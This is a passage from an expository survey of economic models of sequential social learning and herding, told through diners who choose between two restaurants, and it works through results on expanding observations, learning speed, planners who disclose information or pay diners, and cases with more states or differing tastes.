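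Their solution uses the earlier tips. They divide the line into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with one revealer in each group. The revealed tips, read as the digits of a binary number with 1 for A and 0 for B, determine which diner is the next revealer. If the first diner reveals a tip for A, the third diner is the next revealer. If she reveals a tip for B, the fifth diner is next, and if his tip favours A, the thirteenth is next. Anyone who sees the full history can work out who the revealers were, and every other diner follows the majority of the revealers' tips and her own.

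The proof guarantees an error of at most about 2n^(−0.04) for the n-th diner when tips are right 70 per cent of the time. This bound is above 1, and so uninformative, until n exceeds 33 million. The rule does much better than the bound. The thousandth diner, if she is not a revealer, decides from ten tips and is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and the millionth decides from twenty and is wrong about 3 per cent of the time. The error falls much faster under Peres and colleagues' rule because about 280 of the first million diners reveal their tips, compared with about 20 here.

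## What if agents see some other part of the past?

Most people see where a few friends or a famous critic went, not the whole line or exactly the last one or two choices. In a paper circulated in 2008 and published in a journal in 2011, Acemoglu and colleagues worked out when self-interested diners learn the truth in such cases.

A diner's neighbourhood is the set of earlier diners she sees. It may be fixed in advance or random, but it must be drawn independently of every other diner's neighbourhood. She knows who is in her own neighbourhood and how likely the other diners were to see any given person, but not whom they actually saw. Seeing the full history and seeing only one predecessor are special cases.

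### When a few early diners are everyone's only source

Suppose that all private beliefs between 0 and 1 are equally common and that the first ten diners each see the diner before them. Everyone after that sees only where the tenth diner went. The tenth diner is wrong 6.9 per cent of the time. The eleventh and everyone after her are wrong 6.5 per cent of the time. The error rate stops falling even though signals are unbounded, because each of these later diners has only her own signal to add to the tenth diner's choice.

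Acemoglu and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition they call expanding observations. For any fixed number K, the chance that the nth diner sees nobody outside the first K must tend to 0 as n grows. If the condition fails, then for some K, infinitely many diners have at least some fixed positive chance of seeing nobody outside the first K, and learning in probability is impossible.

Most ways of watching others meet the condition, including seeing all earlier diners, seeing only the previous diner, and seeing one earlier diner picked at random. The line can even split into separate groups. If even-numbered diners see only even-numbered ones and odd-numbered diners see only odd-numbered ones, each group learns by itself. Everyone can also see the same diner, as long as she is not the only one they see.

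With random links, the condition can fail narrowly. Suppose the nth diner independently sees each earlier diner with probability A/(n − 1)^C. If C is 1 and A is 5, she sees five people on average, but about 0.7 per cent of diners see nobody, even far down the line. Those diners are wrong a quarter of the time, so the chance of a mistake never falls below about 0.17 per cent. If C is less than 1, the number of people she sees grows without limit, and diners with unbounded signals learn the truth.

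### Why expanding observations are enough for unbounded signals

The main theorem is that diners learn in probability whenever signals are unbounded and observations are expanding. The proof extends the improvement principle. A diner who sees several people could ignore all but the most accurate of them, so she does at least as well as if she saw only that person. If everyone from the hundredth diner on is right at least 80 per cent of the time, nearly every diner far enough down the line sees one of them and improves on 80 per cent by at least some fixed amount. Accuracy therefore cannot level off below 100 per cent, just as when each diner sees only the previous choice.

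This proof avoids the question of what diners infer from their neighbourhoods, which can be surprising. In an example from the paper, the second to seventh diners each see only the first diner, and the eighth sees all seven. The first four diners go to A and the next three to B. The eighth should then put the probability that B is better at 96 per cent. If the first diner chose well, each of the next six had a 1 in 16 chance of choosing differently, but if she chose badly the chance was 7 in 16. Since three of the six chose differently, she probably chose badly.

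When signals are unbounded and which predecessors each diner sees is fixed in advance, diners learn the truth if and only if the longest chain of observation leading to the nth diner, in which each person saw the one before, grows without limit as n grows. If each diner sees only the person halfway back to the start of the line, diners still learn in the end, but the chain leading to the millionth diner has only twenty people in it, and she is wrong about 4 per cent of the time. She would be wrong about once in a million times if each diner saw the one just before her.

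The theorem can fail when neighbourhoods are not independent. Suppose the nth diner sees nobody with probability 1/n, and otherwise sees only the most recent diner who saw nobody. The person she sees is almost certainly far down the line, so observations are expanding. But he always decided alone, so she has only his decision and her own signal to go on, and is wrong 18.75 per cent of the time, like the second diner in an ordinary line. If neighbourhoods were independent, she could infer nothing about what he had seen from the fact that she saw him.

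### Learning from weak signals when some diners see nobody

With bounded signals, self-interested diners usually fail to learn the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this when each diner sees every earlier choice and when each sees at most one. They also prove it when each diner sees at most some fixed number of choices, and the latest choice seen comes from further and further down the line as the line grows. This last case includes diners who see the last K choices, or several earlier choices picked at random.

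The argument is much the same as for diners who care about those behind them. If such diners learned the truth, no bounded signal could change the mind of a late diner who saw only visits to A. But even if B is better, all the early diners might go to A, and then everyone after them would too. This argument doesn't apply to the designed rules that work with two visible choices, because diners following them sometimes go against their own judgement.

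In some random networks, self-interested diners nevertheless learn in probability from any informative signals, however weak. Suppose the nth diner sees nobody with probability r(n) and the full history otherwise, where r(n) shrinks to 0 but has an infinite sum, as 1/n does. A diner who sees nobody follows her own tip, so she reveals it as the revealers do in the agreed rules for full history, but without acting against her own interest. Later diners again learn from the people who choose differently from the crowd.

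These diners may even see some earlier choices, as long as those choices could never outweigh the strongest private signal. For example, if private beliefs are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, they could all see the first diner's choice, because it is right 65 per cent of the time and the strongest signals are right 80 per cent of the time.

Like the revealers, the diners who see little or nothing must become rare, and they must be impossible to identify in advance. The result proves that learning is possible, but does little to show that it is practical. With r(n) = 1/n, only about 14 of the first million diners see nobody.

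### Not knowing whom one is watching

*Rational Social Learning by Random Sampling* (Smith and Sørensen, 2013) studies agents who know their own place in line but not the places of the people they see, just as someone who sees a stranger's phone can't tell when he bought it. These agents still learn the truth if signals are unbounded and sampling meets a mild condition. But Acemoglu and colleagues note that learning fails if later agents see any one person too often.

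*Observational learning with position uncertainty* (Monzón and Rapp, 2014) gives an example in which learning fails. Each diner sees the choices of the very first diner and the one just before her, but cannot tell which is which. If the two chose different restaurants, their choices cancel out and she must rely on her own signal. When all private beliefs are equally common, the first diner is wrong a quarter of the time. In lines where the first diner is wrong, a late diner is wrong about 49 per cent of the time, because even a correct predecessor only cancels out the first diner's mistake. Over all lines, the chance of a mistake settles at about 14 per cent. It would fall to 0 if diners could tell the two people apart.

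Banerjee and Fudenberg (2004), in *Word-of-mouth learning*, assume a population so large that luck averages out. In each period, newcomers replace some of the population. Each newcomer asks N people which of two products they chose, and may also hear how satisfied they were. If the samples are representative, N is at least two, and the reports of satisfaction carry any information, everyone eventually chooses the same product. It is the better one if people also know how the initial popularity of each product depends on which is better, and some signals are strong enough to outweigh the prior belief.

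A simplified version shows why two is enough. Suppose each generation replaces the last completely, and everyone has a 70 per cent tip and sees two random members of the previous generation. If the two agree, she copies them, and if they differ, she follows her tip. When a share e of one generation is wrong, the share in the next is

e² + 2e(1 − e) × 0.3 = 0.6e + 0.4e².

The share of mistaken decisions falls from 30 per cent to 21.6, 14.8 and 9.8 per cent, and then towards 0. With a sample of one, it would stay at 30 per cent.

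These signals are bounded, and a single line of diners who each see two random predecessors would not learn the truth from them, because the first few may all be wrong by bad luck and everyone after them may copy the mistake. But in a very large population, the share of the first generation that is right is always 70 per cent.

The result also depends on people seeing representative samples. Banerjee and Fudenberg find that if people are more likely to hear about rare choices, or about very good and very bad experiences, the population may never agree. In the simplified version, if people meet users of a rare product twice as often as its popularity warrants and mistakes are rare, those users' share of the population grows by about a fifth in each generation, so the product never dies out.

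### Not knowing one's own place in line

In Monzón and Rapp's main model, agents may not know their own place in line either. They do know the length of the line. Their samples are stationary, meaning that in the long run the chance of seeing a predecessor depends only on how far back he is. Seeing the previous agent meets this condition, but seeing the first agent, or someone drawn evenly from the whole past, does not.

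They show that with unbounded signals the average share of correct choices tends to 100 per cent as the line gets longer. Suppose each diner sees the one before her and nobody knows her place. The diners who are seen are then the same as the diners who choose, except at the ends of the line, so in a line of T diners the average accuracy of the two groups differs by at most 1/T. But if all private beliefs are equally common, diners who watch people with an average error rate of e are more accurate than those people by e². So e² is at most 1/T, and the average error rate is at most 10 per cent with a hundred diners and 0.1 per cent with a million.

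The improvement holds only on average. Monzón and Rapp describe a line in which everyone knows her place except the second and last diners, who cannot tell which of the two they are. The last diner sees someone who is almost never wrong, but for all she knows, it is the first diner. With the same signals, she so often trusts her own signal when she shouldn't that she is wrong about 1.6 per cent of the time.

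Uncertainty about places lowers accuracy fairly little in their example. In a line of a hundred diners who each see the previous diner's choice, 97.1 per cent choose correctly on average if they know their places and 95.5 per cent if they do not. With bounded signals, agents do at least as well in the long run as someone who chooses alone but receives only the strongest possible signals. If signals are symmetric, the average error is therefore at most β, the same limit as for agents who know their place and see the full history.

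Not knowing the order in advance is more of a problem in an arbitrary network. Guo, Xiong and Gao warn in *Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks* that a small change in the order, the links or the strength of signals can prevent learning, and they look for networks in which people still learn when they act in random order.

### When the people one watches share a source

Two friends who recommend the same restaurant may both be repeating what a third person told them. Dasaratha and He (2019), in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks*, measure how much information is lost in this way. To isolate this loss, they let each agent announce the exact probability she gives to A, so no information is lost in reducing her belief to a choice.

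With the Gaussian signals from the first section, a reading of s gives log-odds of s in favour of A. Suppose the second and third diners both see the first. The second announces log-odds of s₁ + s₂ and the third s₁ + s₃. A fourth diner who sees these two but not the first cannot just add their announcements, because that would count s₁ twice. She does best by giving each announcement a weight of two thirds, which makes her belief as accurate as if she had seen 3⅔ independent signals, including her own, instead of 4. If she also saw the first diner's announcement, she could subtract it once from the sum of the other two and lose no information.

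The loss is much worse when many people share the source. If K people have each seen the same one person, their announcements together carry only as much information as 4K/(K + 1) signals, which is always less than four. Averaging very many of them gives s₁ + 0.5 if A is better and s₁ − 0.5 if B is. This is equivalent to a single signal whose two possible centres are twice as far apart as usual, which is exactly as informative as four ordinary signals. A diner who relied on a million such followers would be wrong about 16 per cent of the time, compared with about three times in ten million if she had a hundred independent signals.

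The same thing happens when each person sees everyone in the previous generation but nobody earlier. The group still learns the truth eventually, but in the long run each generation adds fewer than two signals' worth of information, however many people it contains. With K people in each generation, the share of all signals that ends up in people's beliefs is (2K − 1)/K², which is 19 per cent for generations of ten and 2 per cent for generations of a hundred. If each person also saw one private signal from the previous generation, this share would rise to nearly 100 per cent, because she could then work out what her sources had in common.

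A public average can also hide shared sources. In *Inertia in Social Learning from a Summary Statistic*, Larson (2011) finds that agents who see only a summary of past actions cannot correct for the influence of early actions on later ones. Even a small weight on old actions can then make errors very persistent.

### Should earlier diners see one another?

An extra link that lets a diner see one more person cannot make her worse off, since she can ignore him. But the link may change her choice and what later diners can learn from it. In *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026) ask which pattern of links gives the last diner in a finite line the best chance of being right.

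In their first example, tips are right 90 per cent of the time, indifferent diners go to B, and the third diner sees the first two. If the second diner did not see the first, the third is right 97.2 per cent of the time, because each earlier choice reveals that diner's tip. If the second did see the first, she sometimes goes to B against her own tip, and the third diner's accuracy falls to 93.6 per cent. They call this the responsiveness effect, because diners who see less respond more to their own tips. The example depends on the tie rule. If indifferent diners followed their own tips, the third and fourth diners would do equally well under both arrangements, and the fifth would be the first to benefit from diners seeing less.

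Their second example adds a rare tip that proves A is better. If the second diner sees the first go to B and still goes to A, the third diner knows that the second had the conclusive tip. If the second diner had seen nobody, she might have gone to A because of an ordinary tip. Links between earlier diners therefore help the third diner, through what the paper calls the overturning effect. The gain here is small, from 76.6 to about 77.05 per cent.

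Noguchi and colleagues prove that either effect can dominate in any network. For any pattern of links among the earlier diners, some signals and starting beliefs make that pattern the best one, provided that the last diner sees everybody. This is a strong reason to doubt any general claim that more connected groups learn better, or worse. But they choose each diner's signals and starting belief to suit the network, so the proof does not show which patterns are best in ordinary cases.

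In a more natural comparison, the first M diners choose alone and everyone after them sees the full history. Each diner receives a conclusive tip with some probability and an ordinary tip otherwise. Suppose ordinary tips are right 70 per cent of the time and the line has an odd number of diners. The paper's formulas then imply that everyone except the last diner should choose alone when conclusive tips are rarer than about 11.8 per cent, and that everyone should see the full history when they are more common than about 31.8 per cent. In between, the best M falls as conclusive tips become more common.

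These cut-offs are based only on the last diner's accuracy. The lone diners cannot learn from others, so a planner who cared about them as well would isolate fewer people. The pattern is similar in the paper's calculations for continuous signals, where isolation works best when most private beliefs are moderate, and full history works best when many are close to 0 or 1.

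## How fast do agents learn, and does seeing the full history help?

With unbounded signals, self-interested diners learn the truth whether they see every earlier choice or only the last one. The expected total number of wrong choices is always finite when all signals are public, but it can be infinite when diners see only earlier choices, even if every line eventually settles on the better restaurant.

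Sørensen found an example of this in 1996 and conjectured that the expected total is infinite for every signal distribution (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023, *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*). Hann-Caruthers and colleagues disproved the conjecture, and Rosenberg and Vieille did so separately.

### When the expected number of mistakes is finite

For diners who see the full history, Rosenberg and Vieille found the exact condition. Learning is efficient if and only if

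∫ 1/F(x) dx, with the integral running from 0 to 1,

is finite. Since F(x) shrinks to 0 as x does, the integral is finite only if F does not shrink too quickly, which means that very strong signals must not be too rare.

Strong signals matter because only they can end a wrong run, a stretch in which everyone goes to the worse restaurant. Suppose B is better, but every diner so far has gone to A, and the social belief in B has fallen to a small number u. The next diner goes to B only if her private belief in A is below u, which has probability about 2F(u). If she goes to A, the social belief in B falls by about 2uF(u). When F(u) is tiny, u hardly moves, so the number of diners who choose while it stays near the same value is large, and proportional to 1/[2uF(u)].

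Long wrong runs are also unlikely, since the chance that one lasts until the social belief in B has fallen to u is roughly proportional to u. Multiplying this chance by the number of diners cancels the u and leaves 1/[2F(u)]. Summing over all values of u gives the integral.

A line of diners can have more than one run of wrong choices, but it rarely has many. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues show that the chance of at least n switches between the restaurants falls exponentially with n, whatever the signals. Each time a diner chooses correctly, there is at least some fixed chance that everyone after her does too. The total number of mistakes therefore depends mainly on how long the wrong runs last.

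When F(q) behaves like a constant times q^α near 0, the integral is finite only if α is below 1. A larger α means strong signals are rarer. Private beliefs ten times closer to 0 are about 3 times rarer if α is ½, 10 times rarer if α is 1 and 100 times rarer if α is 2. When all private beliefs are equally common, α is exactly 1, so learning just fails to be efficient.

### Seeing everything and seeing one choice

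Rosenberg and Vieille found that the same condition determines whether learning is efficient when each diner sees only the previous diner's choice. They state this in their abstract for any distribution of signals, but their proof assumes that signals are symmetric between the two restaurants and that F(q) is at most Cq^α near 0 for some positive C and α. The second assumption excludes only distributions that make extremely strong evidence very common.

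The error formula for one-predecessor observation shows why the conditions agree. At each step the error falls by 2∫F, where the integral runs from 0 to the current error x. The expected number of mistakes is therefore finite only if the integral of x/∫F is. Because F never decreases, ∫F lies between (x/2)F(x/2) and xF(x), so x/∫F lies between 1/F(x) and 2/F(x/2). The integrals of x/∫F and 1/F are therefore either both finite or both infinite.

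Rosenberg and Vieille also found the speed of learning when F behaves like q^α. If each diner sees one predecessor, the chance that the nth diner is wrong falls like n^(−1/α). If each diner sees the full history, the chance that none of the first n diners has chosen correctly falls at the same rate. The table shows the one-predecessor case for signals with F(q) = ½(2q)^α up to q = ½ and the matching shape above it.

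| α | Error falls like | 1st diner wrong | 10th | 100th | 1,000th | Expected mistakes among first thousand | Among first million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1/n² | 16.7% | 1.7% | 0.04% | 0.0004% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1/n | 25% | 6.9% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 5.4 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 1/√n | 33.3% | 16.7% | 6.0% | 1.9% | 36 | 1,220 |

Learning is inefficient in both of the last two rows, but the practical difference is large. When α is 1, the expected number of mistakes grows without limit but is only about twelve for a line of a million diners, compared with over a thousand when α is 2.

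For α = 1, Rosenberg and Vieille find that when each diner sees one predecessor, the nth diner is wrong with probability close to 1/n. When diners see the full history, the probability that none of the first n diners chooses correctly is close to 1/(πn), or about 0.32/n. These are probabilities of different events, so we can't use them to measure how much more accurate diners are with the full history.

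When all private beliefs are equally common, the odds in favour of the crowd's restaurant are about 2n to 1 after n diners. The nth diner with full history is therefore wrong with probability close to 1/(2n), half the error rate of a diner who sees only one predecessor's choice. The gap is smaller early in the line. The third diner is wrong 15.0 per cent of the time with full history and 15.2 per cent when seeing one predecessor, and the tenth diner is wrong 5.9 and 6.9 per cent of the time. In the long run, the error rate of diners who see one predecessor is 2.25 times that of diners with full history for α = ½, and about 1.7 times for α = 2.

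Seeing the full history thus helps by a constant factor, which cannot turn an infinite total into a finite one. Public signals help far more. Rosenberg and Vieille calculate that, for the same private beliefs, the probability of error with public signals falls roughly like (π/4)^n, or by about a fifth with each extra diner. The hundredth diner would be wrong less than once in ten billion times.

### An early success and endless mistakes

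Researchers also measure the speed of learning by the time until someone first chooses correctly. *On uniform boundedness of sequential social learning* (Kavaler, 2019) describes this measure alongside the total number of wrong choices. When agents see the full history, the expected values of both are finite under the same condition. When each agent sees only one predecessor, one expected value can be finite while the other is infinite.

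Suppose again that all private beliefs are equally common, and that the first n diners have all chosen the wrong restaurant. The next diner breaks the run with probability about 1/n if she sees the full history, and about 2/n if she sees only one predecessor's choice. In the second case she doesn't know that everyone before went to the same restaurant, so she trusts the choice she sees less than someone who has seen the whole run would.

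This difference determines whether the expected wait for the first right choice is finite. When each diner sees only one predecessor, the chance that the first n diners are all wrong falls like 4/n², which has a finite sum, and on average the first right choice comes from the second diner. When diners see the full history, the chance falls like 1/(πn), whose sum is infinite, so the expected wait is infinite too. The wait is still short in any realistic line, averaging only about 5.5 diners if the line stops after a million.

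When each diner sees only the choice before hers, the mistakes come later in the line. If the nth diner's predecessor is at the better restaurant, the nth diner chooses the worse one with probability about 1/n². If she does, the mistake lasts for about n more diners on average, because diners that late in the line have good reason to trust the choice before theirs. Such mistakes by the nth diner therefore add about n × 1/n² = 1/n expected mistakes, and the sum of 1/n over all n is infinite.

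A lapse does less damage when diners see the full history, because it raises the odds in favour of the wrong restaurant to only just over 2 to 1. The line recovers about as quickly as it would from a mistake by one of the first few diners.

### Gaussian signals

Gaussian signals fail the condition by a wide margin, because F(q) shrinks faster than any power of q. In the example from the first section, if B is better, about one diner in 50,000 gets evidence favoring B by at least 99 to 1, and about one in 13 billion gets evidence favoring B by at least 999 to 1.

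Hann-Caruthers and colleagues worked out how slowly the social belief grows in this case. With public signals, the log-odds in favour of the better restaurant rise by an average of one half per diner. When diners see only choices, the log-odds after n diners eventually grow like √(2 ln n). After a million diners, the odds are only a few hundred to one, about what eleven public signals would give, and the millionth diner is still wrong about 0.4 per cent of the time.

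For every signal distribution, agents learn more slowly from choices than from signals. Each visit to the crowd's restaurant adds to the log-odds roughly the chance that the visitor would have gone elsewhere if the crowd were wrong. This chance tends to 0 as the social belief approaches certainty, so later visits add less and less. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues prove that the log-odds after n agents, divided by n, always tend to 0. They also prove that for any rate slower than n, such as n/log n, some signal distribution makes the log-odds grow at least that fast.

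The expected time until the last mistake is infinite with Gaussian signals, because the chance that the nth agent makes the first mistake falls hardly faster than 1/n. When strong signals are common enough, the expected time is finite. In one family of examples, the chance that a signal's log-likelihood ratio favours the right restaurant by more than x falls like 1/x^k. With k = 1, evidence of at least a million to one is only half as common as evidence of at least a thousand to one. In these examples, very long runs of mistakes are extremely unlikely.

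Kavaler looks for classes of signals that share one upper limit on the expected number of mistakes. Suppose the first k diners all make the same choice. The next diner is more likely to choose differently if the first k are wrong than if they are right. Kavaler requires the difference between these two probabilities to exceed ψ/(k + 1)^ν for every k, where ψ and ν are fixed numbers between 0 and 1. For all signals that meet this condition, the expected number of mistakes and the expected wait until the first correct choice have upper limits that depend only on ψ and ν.

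This condition is stricter than efficiency. When F behaves like q^α, the difference shrinks like 1/(αk), which is too fast for any ν below 1, even if learning is efficient. The signals in the previous example, whose tails fall like 1/x^k, satisfy the condition.

Gaussian readings can also differ between the states in spread instead of average. Suppose readings centre on 0 in both states but vary more if B is better, so that a reading far from 0 in either direction is strong evidence for B. Rosenberg and Vieille show that, for lines in which B is better, the integral is finite exactly when the variance of the readings is more than twice what it would be if A were better.

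These results concern averages over infinitely long lines of agents. Bikhchandani and colleagues credit Gale with the point that, in practice, an observer may be unable to tell very slow learning from a wrong cascade, in which learning has stopped.

### Watching someone picked at random

The condition does not carry over to every pattern of observation. *Lower Bounds on the Rate of Learning in Social Networks* (Lobel, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2009) compares diners who see the choice just before theirs with diners who each see one earlier choice picked at random. It assumes that strong signals become rarer no faster than some power of their strength. The error then falls at least as fast as an inverse power of n when diners see the previous choice, but the paper guarantees only an inverse power of log n when they see a random one.

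When all private beliefs are equally common, they found the exact rates, 1/n and 1/log n. (Their general formula guarantees only n^(−1/3) for the first of these, so it can be far too pessimistic.)

| Chance that a diner is wrong | Sees the previous choice | Sees a random earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100th | 0.9% | 10.6% |
| 1,000th | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| 1,000,000th | 0.0001% | 5.4% |

Learning is slow under random sampling because later diners keep seeing old choices. When each diner sees the previous choice, exactly one later diner sees every choice and improves on it. When diners sample at random, a diner with n predecessors sees the latest choice with probability only 1/n, so the average quality of the choices people see barely changes.

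The chain of observation behind each diner is also short, averaging about 14 links for the millionth diner. She is about as accurate as the fourteenth diner in a line where each diner sees the previous diner's choice.

Rosenberg and Vieille prove that learning from one random earlier choice is inefficient however small α is. For α = ½, an endless line of diners makes fewer than one mistake on average if each diner sees the previous choice, but infinitely many if each sees a random earlier one.

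They also consider diners who arrive in groups, where everyone in a group chooses at the same time after seeing all earlier groups' choices. If all private beliefs are equally common and each group's size is at most a fixed multiple of the previous group's size, the expected wait for the first right choice is still infinite.

### How much the history is worth to one diner

The value of seeing earlier choices also depends on the signals. Sato and Shimizu (2025), in *Value of History in Social Learning*, define it as the gain in a diner's expected payoff from seeing the full history as well as her own signal, compared with her signal alone. This value is positive only when signals are informative but not conclusive, because conclusive signals leave her nothing to gain from the history, and worthless signals make other diners' choices uninformative too.

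Agents learn most from their predecessors when signals are all-or-nothing. For example, a diner choosing alone between two restaurants is right 70 per cent of the time with either a tip that is 70 per cent accurate or a signal that reveals the better restaurant 40 per cent of the time and is otherwise worthless. With the all-or-nothing signal, diners who learn the truth act on it and the rest copy the crowd, so the second diner is right 82 per cent of the time and the tenth 99.7 per cent. With the 70 per cent tips, even late diners are right at most 84.5 per cent of the time.

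If the signal is worthless with probability ε, seeing the history raises the ith diner's chance of being right by (ε − ε^i)/2. This gain is largest when ε = (1/i)^(1/(i−1)). For the second diner, the largest gain is 12.5 percentage points, at ε = 0.5. For the tenth, it is about 35 points, at ε ≈ 0.77.

With these signals, seeing only the last choice helps as much as seeing the whole history. A diner who learns nothing from her own signal copies her predecessor, whose choice is wrong only if no diner so far has learned the truth.

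Sato and Shimizu then suppose that one company records the choices and sells access to them. It can charge each diner exactly what the history is worth to her, so it gains when people's own signals are poor. The more the company cares about future sales, the larger the share of worthless signals it prefers. If it values each sale at 99 per cent of the one before, it prefers about 91 per cent of signals to be worthless. The diners would rather have conclusive signals and not need to buy the history.

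### Can a planner speed things up?

A planner who could set the diners' rules could make learning efficient. Suppose all private beliefs are equally common and n diners in a row have gone to A. A self-interested diner goes to B only if her private belief in A is below about 1/(2n). The planner could instead tell her to go to B whenever it is below n^(−2/3). After a thousand visits to A, this raises the cut-off from 0.05 per cent to 1 per cent.

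If the crowd is wrong, the next diner now leaves it with a probability of about 2 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, so runs of wrong choices end much sooner. If the crowd is right, she leaves it with probability n^(−4/3), or one in 10,000 after a thousand visits. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the extra mistakes need not undermine the result. Arieli and colleagues find that diners who slightly underrate one another's signals behave similarly.

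Brandl and colleagues ask what a planner can do when diners still choose for themselves. The planner sees every choice but none of the signals. He decides what each diner learns about earlier choices, which can be everything, nothing, the last few choices or a hint that depends on chance. He can also offer her a payment for choosing a particular restaurant, on a scale where being right is worth 1 to her.

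If F behaves like q^α with α at least 1, learning is inefficient without help, and no way of disclosing earlier choices makes it efficient by itself. This theorem settles a question that Rosenberg and Vieille left open, at least for signals of this kind. Payments can help only if the planner offers sums arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often, so no finite budget for offers is enough.

Information alone fails because it cannot make diners' choices both accurate and revealing. A diner who knows a lot about earlier choices rarely goes wrong, but she relies on them so much that her own choice reveals little of what she privately knows. If she knew less about them, her choice would reveal more, but she would make more mistakes.

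In the proof, let e be the chance that a diner would be wrong if she used only what the planner told her. When all private beliefs are equally common, her own signal points to the worse restaurant a quarter of the time, so even after using it she is wrong with probability at least e/4. Her choice also teaches the planner little, moving his log-odds by at most a fixed multiple of e on average when α is at least 1.

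Suppose the expected number of mistakes were finite. The values of e would then have a finite sum, and so would the expected movements of the planner's log-odds. But if he learns the truth, his log-odds must grow without limit, so the expected number of mistakes must be infinite. The argument fails when α is below 1, because a choice can then move the log-odds by far more than e.

Payments have a similar problem. Suppose the crowd is at A and the planner offers 0.9 to anyone who goes to B. When the social belief in A is near certainty, this multiplies the cut-off for going to B by about 19. Wrong runs end sooner, but a fixed multiple does not change how fast the cut-off shrinks as the run continues. Changing that rate requires a growing multiple, so the offers must approach 1. Each diner who goes to A despite such an offer is also stronger evidence for A, which makes the next diner harder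 to attract to B.

The planner rarely has to pay, however. Brandl and colleagues show that if he discloses the full history and offers payments only when the social belief is extreme, he can make learning efficient while keeping the expected total he pays as small as he likes. A diner is paid only if she leaves a crowd that is almost certainly right, and few diners have a signal strong enough to make that worthwhile. But the planner must be able to promise unlimited sums, and diners must believe he would pay them, so a health authority with a fixed budget could not credibly make such an offer.

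Withholding information can still reduce the number of mistakes, as it does when the first few diners choose alone. In an example from Brandl and colleagues, signals are very rarely conclusive and otherwise right two thirds of the time. Hiding the first diner's choice from the second lowers the chance that an early crowd forms around the wrong choice from about a third to about 7 in 27. Nobody yet knows which way of disclosing earlier choices minimizes total mistakes.

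## Do the results hold with more possibilities, more choices or different tastes?

The results so far concern two possible states, two choices and agents who all want the same thing. Changing any of these can change the answer. For example, agents with bounded signals can learn the truth if they have more choices, and agents with unbounded signals can fail to learn it if their tastes differ.

### Choices that reveal beliefs

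A choice between two restaurants shows only which side of a cut-off the diner's belief falls on. Suppose instead that each diner puts a mark on a scale from 0 to 1. The truth is 1 if A is better and 0 if B is, and she loses the square of the distance between her mark and the truth. Her best mark is the probability she gives to A being better, so anyone who sees it knows her belief exactly.

If tips are right 70 per cent of the time, a first diner with a tip for A marks 0.7. The second diner marks 0.845 if her tip also favours A, and 0.5 if it favours B. A third diner who sees only the mark of 0.845 does not need to know what the first diner did, because the second diner has already taken it into account. She combines the odds implied by that mark, about 5.4 to 1 for A, with her own tip and reaches the same belief as if she had seen all three tips.

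The same is true of everyone after her, so diners who see one predecessor's mark do as well as diners who see the full history, or even every tip. The eleventh diner's mark is on the correct side of one half 92 per cent of the time. If each diner instead sees only the previous diner's choice between two restaurants, accuracy stays at 70 per cent.

No cascade can start on this scale, because any informative signal changes the agent's choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues credit Ali (2018) with the general point that cascades cannot occur when choices are responsive, meaning that they vary with the agent's private signal. In *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2024) show that agents who choose from the whole scale learn from any informative signals, however weak, in any network with expanding observations.

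Banerjee's agents have infinitely many choices and still herd, because they earn nothing unless they choose exactly right. Lee showed in 1993 that wrong cascades can also occur when the scale of choices has gaps. In an example from Chen, agents can mark their belief in A only as 0 or as anything from 0.5 to 1. If tips are right 70 per cent of the time, the social belief in A is 7 per cent once tips for B outnumber tips for A by three. A tip for A then raises it only to 15.5 per cent, which is closer to 0 than to 0.5, so everyone marks 0 from then on. If A is better, this happens with probability (3/7)³, or about 8 per cent.

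### When a third choice makes learning worse

Real choices usually come in discrete steps, and adding a step can make outcomes worse. Suppose diners can mark only 0 or 1. A first diner whose tip is 70 per cent likely to be right follows it and has an expected loss of 0.3. Under the own-tip rule, late diners are wrong 15.5 per cent of the time, so their average loss is 0.155.

If diners can also mark 0.5, the first diner does so whatever her tip, because her loss is then 0.25 for certain, less than the 0.3 she would lose on average by following her tip. Her mark gives the second diner no information, so the second diner is in the same position, and everyone marks 0.5. The third mark helps the first diner a little but raises late diners' average loss from 0.155 to 0.25.

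With five evenly spaced marks, diners use their tips until one side leads by four, and settle at the wrong end only 3.3 per cent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that the loss tends to 0 as the number of marks grows, but not steadily. When tips are right 51 per cent of the time, everyone chooses 0.5 from the start, even with 49 marks.

### When tastes differ

Smith and Sørensen found another way for learning to fail, which can happen even with unbounded signals. Suppose the food at a new restaurant is either hot or mild, with equal probability, and each diner decides whether to go. Sixty per cent of diners like hot food, and they go unless they think the chance that it is hot is below 20 per cent. The other 40 per cent dislike it, and they go only if they think that chance is below 40 per cent. Nobody knows other diners' tastes. If all private beliefs between 0 and 1 are equally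 common, the first diner goes with these probabilities:

| | If the food is hot | If the food is mild |
|---|---|---|
| Diner who likes hot food | 96% | 64% |
| Diner who dislikes hot food | 16% | 64% |
| Diner of unknown taste | 64% | 64% |

A visit is equally likely in both states, as is a decision to stay away, so observers learn nothing from either and the social belief stays at 50 per cent forever. Every diner still uses her signal, and both groups keep splitting between going and staying away, so this is not a cascade. Smith and Sørensen call it confounded learning.

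In this example the two groups' choices cancel out only when the social belief is 50 per cent, but the belief doesn't have to start there, because a belief that comes close to such a point tends to be drawn towards it. Near 50 per cent, each visit shrinks the gap between the social belief and 50 per cent by about 12 per cent, and each decision to stay away widens it by about 21 per cent. Since 64 per cent of diners go, the gap typically halves about every 57 diners. Smith and Sørensen show that this kind of stability is common in models of Bayesian learning, and they describe confounded learning as a robust possibility.

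If diners knew one another's tastes, each choice would be informative again, and they would learn the truth.

### Why three states are harder than two

With two states, evidence against one is always evidence for the other, but this isn't true with three. Suppose the right dose of a drug is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 units. Each doctor gets a reading from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the right dose. A very low reading makes 1 almost certain, and a very high reading makes 3 almost certain. But readings near 2 are also fairly common when the right dose is 1 or 3, so no single reading can make 2 more than about 45 per cent likely.

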